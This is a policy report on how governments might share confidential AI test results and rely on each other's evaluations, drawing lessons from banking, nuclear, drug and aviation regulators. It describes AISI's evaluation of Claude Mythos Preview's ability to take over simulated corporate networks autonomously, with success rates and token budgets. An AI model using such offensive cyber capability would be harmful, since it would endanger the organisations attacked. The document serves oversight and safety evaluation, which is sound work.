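A large bank may have branches and subsidiaries in dozens of countries, each with its own supervisor. A supervisory college brings these supervisors together to discuss the bank. The home supervisor, which oversees the parent company, normally chairs the college. Supervisors of the most important subsidiaries often form a smaller core group, which sees more information than the full college.

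Each member of a supervisory college already holds confidential information about its own part of the bank, usually because the law requires the bank to provide it. Members exchange risk assessments, inspection findings and crisis plans, and each remains bound by its national secrecy law. EU law lets a supervisor from outside the EU join an EU-led college only if the EU authorities involved consider its confidentiality rules equivalent to theirs. An official who leaks information may face punishment at home, and the college can exclude a supervisor that the other members no longer trust.

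Sharing information doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. In the late 1980s, bank supervisors from several countries formed an early supervisory college, a group for sharing information about a single bank, to monitor the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. The bank had spread its business so widely that no single authority oversaw all of it. It continued to operate until July 1991, when regulators closed it because of massive fraud.

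Institutes could form a similar group for each leading developer. For OpenAI, CAISI might chair a college that included AISI and the EU AI Office. OpenAI would know who could receive its information, which might make it more willing to approve sharing in advance. However, the home government would have a lot of control over the other members' access. If the White House wanted AISI to wait, as it reportedly did in September 2026, a college chaired by CAISI would probably make AISI wait.

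### Nuclear inspectors who keep states' secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors need to know how much material a country has and how its nuclear plants work. A treaty between the country and the agency requires the country to disclose this information, whether it belongs to the state or to a private company.

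The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement also forbids the agency to pass most of what it learns to other states. Officials may give specific information to the agency's 35-country board when the board needs it to apply the agreement, and the agency may publish summaries if the states concerned agree. Other governments therefore learn the agency's conclusion about a country but not, in principle, the details behind it.

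A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, as long as they can examine the documents again later. An addition to the standard agreement, which many countries have accepted, lets a state limit what inspectors see on a visit to protect commercial secrets or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, provided the inspectors can still reach a conclusion. This is difficult because a state that wants to hide something can claim to be protecting a secret.

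The Additional Protocol requires the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to have procedures for handling breaches of confidentiality. The agency can discipline or dismiss its staff, but it has little power over the governments on its board. Its restricted reports on Iran regularly reach journalists within hours, and Iran has repeatedly complained. In 2012, hackers published experts' contact details stolen from an old IAEA server.

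Inspectors may also be loyal to their own governments. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had placed spies on a separate United Nations team that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. If institutes borrowed each other's staff for tests, a developer might reasonably ask what the borrowed staff would tell their own countries' intelligence agencies.

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. If institutes followed the IAEA's approach to confidentiality, they would send test results to one trusted body that reported only its conclusions. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the figure with a country's records, but institutes have no equally settled way to measure whether a model is dangerous. Governments would therefore have more reason to ask for the details behind a conclusion.

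### Joint reviews of new reactors

American and Canadian nuclear regulators share confidential information because companies want to sell the same reactor in both countries. The two regulators signed a memorandum in August 2019 to cooperate on technical reviews of new designs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Joint Reports* page. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation joined them in a three-way memorandum on 12 March 2024, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory Cooperation Council work plan for small modular reactors*.

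A nuclear reactor's designer must show its confidential drawings, safety calculations and fuel details to each country's regulator to get permission to build there. A company can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep parts of a filing from the public by explaining in a sworn statement why they are confidential. The designer has a strong reason to let regulators share this information with each other, because separate reviews could produce conflicting demands and force it to redesign the reactor for each country.

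Westinghouse sent the same report on its eVinci reactor to the US and Canadian nuclear regulators. The company wants to load the fuel in a factory and ship the reactor ready to use. Neither regulator had licensed this before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too*. The two regulators also jointly reviewed a paper from X-energy, which is developing a gas-cooled reactor.

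The US and Canadian nuclear regulators' largest joint project concerns the BWRX-300, a small reactor that utilities in Tennessee and Ontario want to build. Under a charter signed in September 2022, the regulators share expertise, use each other's analysis and look for checks they can do together, according to the NRC. Each still makes its own licensing decision. Canada approved construction of the first BWRX-300 in April 2025.

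The three-way memorandum goes further by allowing a full joint technical review. The regulators must first set up a body to govern the review, according to ONR's *MOC on Advanced Reactor and Small Modular Reactor Technologies*. There appears to be no public report of a leak from these joint reviews. If one occurred, national secrecy laws would apply to the officials responsible, and the designer could refuse further joint reviews, though its design would still need each regulator's approval.

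These reviews resemble AI testing because the regulators have little precedent for the designs they assess. The regulators often start with one narrow question, such as how to classify safety equipment, long before a company applies for a licence. They also publish joint reports, some about a particular company's design and others on general subjects. NRC points out that a general report on a type of reactor fuel can help regulators in other countries. AISI and CAISI could likewise begin with one part of a developer's safeguards and publish the general lessons.

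### The systems compared

| System | Who holds the secret? | What permits its release? | What does the recipient promise? | What can follow a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA commitments | Drug companies and the FDA | A regulation, and the 2012 law for trade secrets | No public disclosure without permission, with limits set by its own disclosure laws | Report within a day, a halt to sharing, an end to the commitment |
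| Securities memoranda | Banks, brokers and regulators | National laws, which other regulators check before a member signs | Use for the stated purpose or closely related ones, with consent for anything else | Review, publicity, suspension, expulsion |
| Supervisory colleges | An international bank and its supervisors | National banking laws and agreements between supervisors | Secrecy equivalent to the other members' | Punishment under national law, exclusion |
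| IAEA safeguards | States and nuclear companies | A treaty with each state | To report conclusions and keep most details from other states | Discipline for staff, but little remedy against governments |
| Joint reactor reviews | The reactor's designer | The designer's cooperation, national law and the regulators' memorandum | To protect the designer's files under national law | Punishment under national law, loss of the designer's cooperation |

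### Why the comparison with AI is imperfect

A drug company has to show the FDA its next product to sell it in the US, even if it is angry that the FDA warned Japan about a contaminated medicine. An AI developer that objects to AISI sharing its information can refuse the next test. AISI would also fail the first question in IOSCO's entry screening, because no law lets it obtain a company's records. The EU AI Office could pass that question, at least for models on sale in Europe.

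Drug, financial and nuclear regulators also have more settled standards than AI institutes do. Drug factory inspectors in Europe and America check for similar things, so they can usually understand each other's findings. AI institutes are still working out how to get the same score when they test the same model.

AI testing also moves faster. The enhanced securities memorandum gives a regulator seven working days to acknowledge an ordinary request, which is at least nine calendar days. SecureBio had only 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so acknowledgment alone could have taken up much of that time. Securities regulators can make urgent requests by phone or email, and institutes would need to treat most requests as urgent.

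A stolen AI test record may contain a working cyberattack, whereas a stolen drug recipe mainly helps a competitor. Expelling the institute that leaked the record would not help the victims of an attack. The IAEA's practice of letting inspectors read sensitive documents on site therefore suits such records better than the FDA's practice of sending complete reports.

### What institutes could copy

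Institutes could adopt the FDA's written statement of authority without a new law. Before receiving confidential information, each institute would explain which laws let it refuse a journalist's request for that information and which might force it to disclose it. AISI would then know before sending a report to Brussels that the EU could promise only to use its legal exceptions in good faith. Institutes could also promise to report a breach within one day. They could promise to get the owner's permission before publishing anything, which Australia and Canada did not promise in their memorandum.

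The Network's members could copy IOSCO's promise to send useful information without waiting for a request, since Canada can't ask about a flaw in its water systems that it doesn't know exists. A shared entry test would also let members approve a new recipient once, instead of each checking it separately. The test should cover secrecy and security but not powers to compel companies, because requiring such powers would exclude AISI and CAISI. The FDA already defines its foreign counterparts fairly broadly, including research and standard-setting among the relevant functions.

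Securities regulators may use shared information in prosecutions and public hearings. Institutes should not copy this permission. Financial companies have to tolerate it because they can't opt out, but an AI developer would probably stop volunteering for tests if it expected the results to be used as evidence against it.

The most valuable feature is the FDA's power to share trade secrets with a foreign government, without the company's permission, to warn it about a dangerous drug. Congress could give CAISI a similar power for models likely to cause serious harm, and could protect the warnings CAISI receives from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The drug law's threshold would be easier to apply than a vague exception for "urgent danger", though lawyers would still argue about what makes harm likely when a model is unreleased. Developers who disliked this power might also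 test less with CAISI.

Such a law would help only if officials had certified the recipients and signed agreements with them before an emergency. Even with a law and a willing partner in Europe, the FDA took five years to do this.

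## Can one government rely on another's test?

A government that can't test a model itself can still use a partner's result, but it has to decide how much to rely on that result. Medicines and aviation regulators have made such decisions for decades, sometimes well and sometimes disastrously. Their experience suggests that other governments can already act on a warning from AISI, but should be more careful with a reassuring result.

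### From reading a report to accepting a decision

World Health Organization (WHO) guidance from 2021 describes steps medicines regulators can take towards relying on each other's work. Two regulators can start by exchanging assessment reports, so that each learns how the other works. They can then share the work on a company's application. One might check the laboratory data while the other checks the clinical trials, but each still makes its own decision.

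Reliance means giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment. The relying regulator remains responsible for its own decision, even if the assessment turns out to be wrong. Recognition means accepting another regulator's decision without further assessment, and it usually requires a binding law or treaty. Either can be one-sided, so Kenya could rely on AISI even if AISI never relied on Kenya.

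WHO suggests that regulators might start with lower-risk products. They must always check that the product is essentially the same as the one their partner assessed, including its ingredients, strength and manufacturing process. WHO also recommends relying on an original assessment where possible, and warns that lack of access to complete reports can be a major barrier.

AI institutes have mostly taken only early steps toward relying on each other's tests. Members of the Network have exchanged test records on public models, and Britain and the United States have shared work on two unreleased ones. Recognition is hard to apply to AISI because AISI tests models but doesn't approve them. Another government could accept AISI's measurements but would still have to decide what to do about them.

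### Drug factories and new medicines

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but never fully carried out the agreement. They tried again in 2017. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA assessed each EU country's inspectors separately, accepting the first group in November 2017 and the last country, Slovakia, in July 2019. The agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines, and either side may inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time.

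In the year to September 2025, the FDA recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign agencies, with 368 listed under the EU and 24 under Britain, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. The FDA itself made 897 routine inspections abroad, though that figure includes medical device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover. The report doesn't show how many trips the agreement saved. But any time saved in Europe could be valuable in China and India, where the FDA had no recognised inspections to use and made 397 of its own.

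Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses approvals from foreign regulators to make its own decisions faster. Under its *International Recognition Procedure*, which began in January 2024, a company can ask for a shorter review if a trusted regulator, such as the FDA or its Japanese counterpart, has already approved the medicine. The medicine must have the same composition and form as the approved version. Simple cases take up to 60 days, and more complicated ones, such as a medicine with a new kind of active substance, normally take up to 110.

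Despite its name, MHRA's International Recognition Procedure is a form of reliance, because MHRA still makes a targeted assessment and can reject the medicine. It won't accept a foreign assessment that relied on another regulator's. The company must also supply the foreign regulator's complete assessment, with only personal information redacted.

MHRA (2026) reported median times of 60 and 109 days for the two routes in September 2026, compared with 200 days for established medicines on the ordinary national route. The saving is less clear for new active substances. Their median on the national route was 86 days that month, while *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure* (Wang, Zhang and Uddin) found that those on the 110-day route took an average of 184 days up to May 2025. Because every leading AI model is new, relying on another government's test may not save as much time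 as reliance does for established medicines.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities normally rely heavily on the authority in the country where a manufacturer designs its aircraft. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and others examined selected parts of the design and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest.

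The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. It acted on readings from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

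Faulty sensor readings triggered the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA's review, and the FAA had relied on Boeing, partly by delegating checks to Boeing employees. Approval from Europe or Canada had added little protection because nobody there had independently examined how the software could fail.

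After the second 737 MAX crash, China, the EU and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. EASA then insisted on approving the design changes itself, also reviewed parts of the aircraft that Boeing had not changed, and ran its own test flights. It let the MAX return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with some different conditions. For example, EASA and Canada let pilots silence a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency. EASA promised more independent review of later American designs. Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them.

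EASA kept relying on the FAA but started checking more of the features that could cause a disaster, which is probably the most useful lesson for AI institutes.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, governments outside the United States could learn about its hacking ability from Anthropic or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but could not check it themselves. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

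In the simpler tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder tests use simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack in which the model starts inside a company's network and has to take it over. It would take a skilled human 20 hours.

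AISI gave Mythos ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos completed the attack in three of them, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who let it use more tokens might do better.

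### How certain is 3 out of 10?

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but luck matters a lot with so few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests.

For three successes in ten attempts, the true success rates that fit the result reasonably well range from 6.7% to 65.2%, using an exact 95% interval. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes in ten attempts is C(10,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(10−k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from ten. The lower limit is the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and the upper limit is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of three or fewer.

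This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. It accounts only for luck on this simulated network, not for differences between the simulation and a real company.

A government deciding whether to issue a warning may not need a narrower range. Even at a 6.7% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 50% chance of finishing at least one. But the range is far too wide to compare similar models or to apply a rule that restricts models scoring above, say, 40%. If AISI had run 100 attempts and Mythos had finished 30, the range would be about 21% to 40%, but the test would have used up to 10 billion tokens.

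### What the test record would add

Readers can work out from the published figures that the seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them.

The average doesn't show where each attempt stopped, though. If all seven failed at the same obstacle, a slightly better model might finish nearly every time, but progress might be slower if they failed for seven different reasons. Some might have failed because of faults in the test environment. Members of the Network found such faults in their joint test of AI agents.

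| Question | What AISI published in April | What the test record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was it? | The name, Claude Mythos Preview | The exact version and the test dates |
| Were its safeguards on? | Not stated | Settings and any refusals |
| How hard did AISI try? | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens | Prompts, tools and any set-ups that AISI abandoned |
| Why did attempts fail? | Average steps, and the range across attempts | The last step in each attempt and what went wrong |
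| Did the successes count? | Three complete attacks | Whether the model used a route the designers had not intended |

The Cooling Tower result shows why the reasons for a failure matter. Mythos couldn't complete an attack on industrial equipment, but AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Without that explanation, the result might falsely reassure a Canadian official worried about water-treatment plants.

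AISI could remove the attack commands before sending the record to Canada and still answer most of the questions in the table.

### What should a relying government check?

The model version matters most, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. After publishing its April results, UK AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its May paper, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A Canadian official reassured by the April results would have been wrong within weeks.

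On its own, six out of ten is not clearly better than three out of ten. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine attempts between them, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result and other tests make it much more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger than an earlier one. Some people had used tests of the earlier version to argue that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

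A government relying on another's test also needs to know which safeguards were on during the test. Testing the model with safeguards off shows what a thief might do with a stolen copy, while results with them on are more relevant to use by ordinary customers. If the developer later changes the safeguards, only the results obtained with them off are likely to remain useful.

Testing two models with equal effort can require different settings. In the Network's third exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, according to UK AISI. Mythos, however, was still improving at 100 million tokens. A partner that used a 5-million-token limit for both Mythos and the models in the exercise would greatly underestimate Mythos. Grading can differ too. In the same exercise, two AI models that judged whether agents had behaved safely disagreed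 with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time.

A government should usually put more trust in a finding that a model can do something than in a finding that it can't. A completed attack is good evidence of ability if the test was sound, but a failed one may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt, too few tokens or an old version of the model.

Testers should also state how uncertain they are. In its May report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months before Mythos. It disclosed that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on just over a third of all the tasks. It also showed that the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out. A foreign government can use that information to decide how much to rely on the trend.

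The FAA's delegation of checks to Boeing employees shows why conflicts of interest matter. AISI doesn't let developers run its tests, but it needs their goodwill to get access to their next models. AISI should tell partners whether the developer could edit or block the report, which results AISI left out at the developer's request, and whether any testers own shares in the company. The British government's wish to attract AI investment is another possible conflict, although AISI's criticism of leading models suggests it can still publish unwelcome results.

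Finally, the relying government needs to hear about later changes. MHRA requires companies to tell it without delay if the foreign regulator decides that a medicine's risks may now outweigh its benefits. AI institutes could require similar notice when a developer supplies a stronger version, weakens a safeguard or finds a fault in an earlier test. The institutes would need to act faster than drug regulators, since AISI's first Mythos results were partly out of date within about a month. They could adapt guidance on building reliance programmes from IMDRF (2026), the international forum for medical device regulators, who also deal with fast-changing products.

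### Savings and shared mistakes

Small countries would gain the most from relying on another government's tests. Few could build a network like "The Last Ones", hire people to check it and persuade a developer to provide an unreleased model. They could instead spend their limited money on tests that AISI is unlikely to run, such as tests of whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili.

Developers would save effort too. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that competing national standards could leave companies with overlapping tests. Its author holds a fellowship funded by Google, which would benefit from fewer tests, but the concern is reasonable. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the Network began, so the number of possible testers is growing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI website, also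 expects standardised tests to lower the cost of operating across borders, but recommends allowing for different languages and cultures.

However, a second test can catch errors in the first. Suppose a good test misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If two institutes design their tests independently, both will miss it only one time in 25, but if the second copies the first one's test, both could still miss it one time in five. Institutes could avoid most of the duplication by sharing routine tests and having a second team independently check only the most dangerous abilities, as EASA did with the MAX.

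Some results also don't transfer well between countries. AISI might test an attack on software that British hospitals use but Kenyan hospitals don't. In the Network's agent tests, safeguards overall worked slightly better in English than in other languages, but in some cases they worked worse. A government can rely on a partner's finding about a model's general hacking ability but may still need to test the model in its own languages and on its own systems.

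A country that relied on AISI would also lose its warnings whenever AISI lost access to American models, as it reportedly did for Mythos 5.1. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust", but the article expresses doubt that AISI can cover every threat. A second partner would help only if it had separate access, because the US government could ask a developer to cut off both. Governments that rely on a partner should therefore keep enough experts to read its reports critically and to test models once they go on sale.

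### Proposals for mutual recognition

No two governments appear to have agreed to recognise each other's AI tests. Thurnherr and colleagues made the most direct proposal, for AISI and the EU AI Office. They suggest starting with a memorandum between the two bodies and standardised methods, so that each could use the other's findings. They also suggest that the two bodies agree on how to measure risks and set thresholds, but that each choose thresholds to suit its own risk tolerance.

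It makes sense to separate a test's result from the decision about how to respond. AISI and the AI Office could agree that a model finished an attack in three of ten attempts, even if only the AI Office thought the result justified restrictions. But they would first need to agree on what a good test looks like, and the Network's guidance so far covers only automated tests.

Thurnherr and colleagues also mention that AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This may be the easiest place to start, because a developer could itself send AISI's report to the AI Office, just as drug companies send foreign assessments to MHRA. The two governments would not need a confidentiality arrangement for this, although AISI would have to agree to share the report and would probably remove its secret test questions.

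The AI Office would have to make sure that developers didn't send only the favorable reports. The MHRA asks companies for every version of the foreign regulator's assessment and asks whether any other trusted regulator has refused the medicine. The AI Office could likewise ask developers for the results of every government test of the same model, including any that found serious problems.
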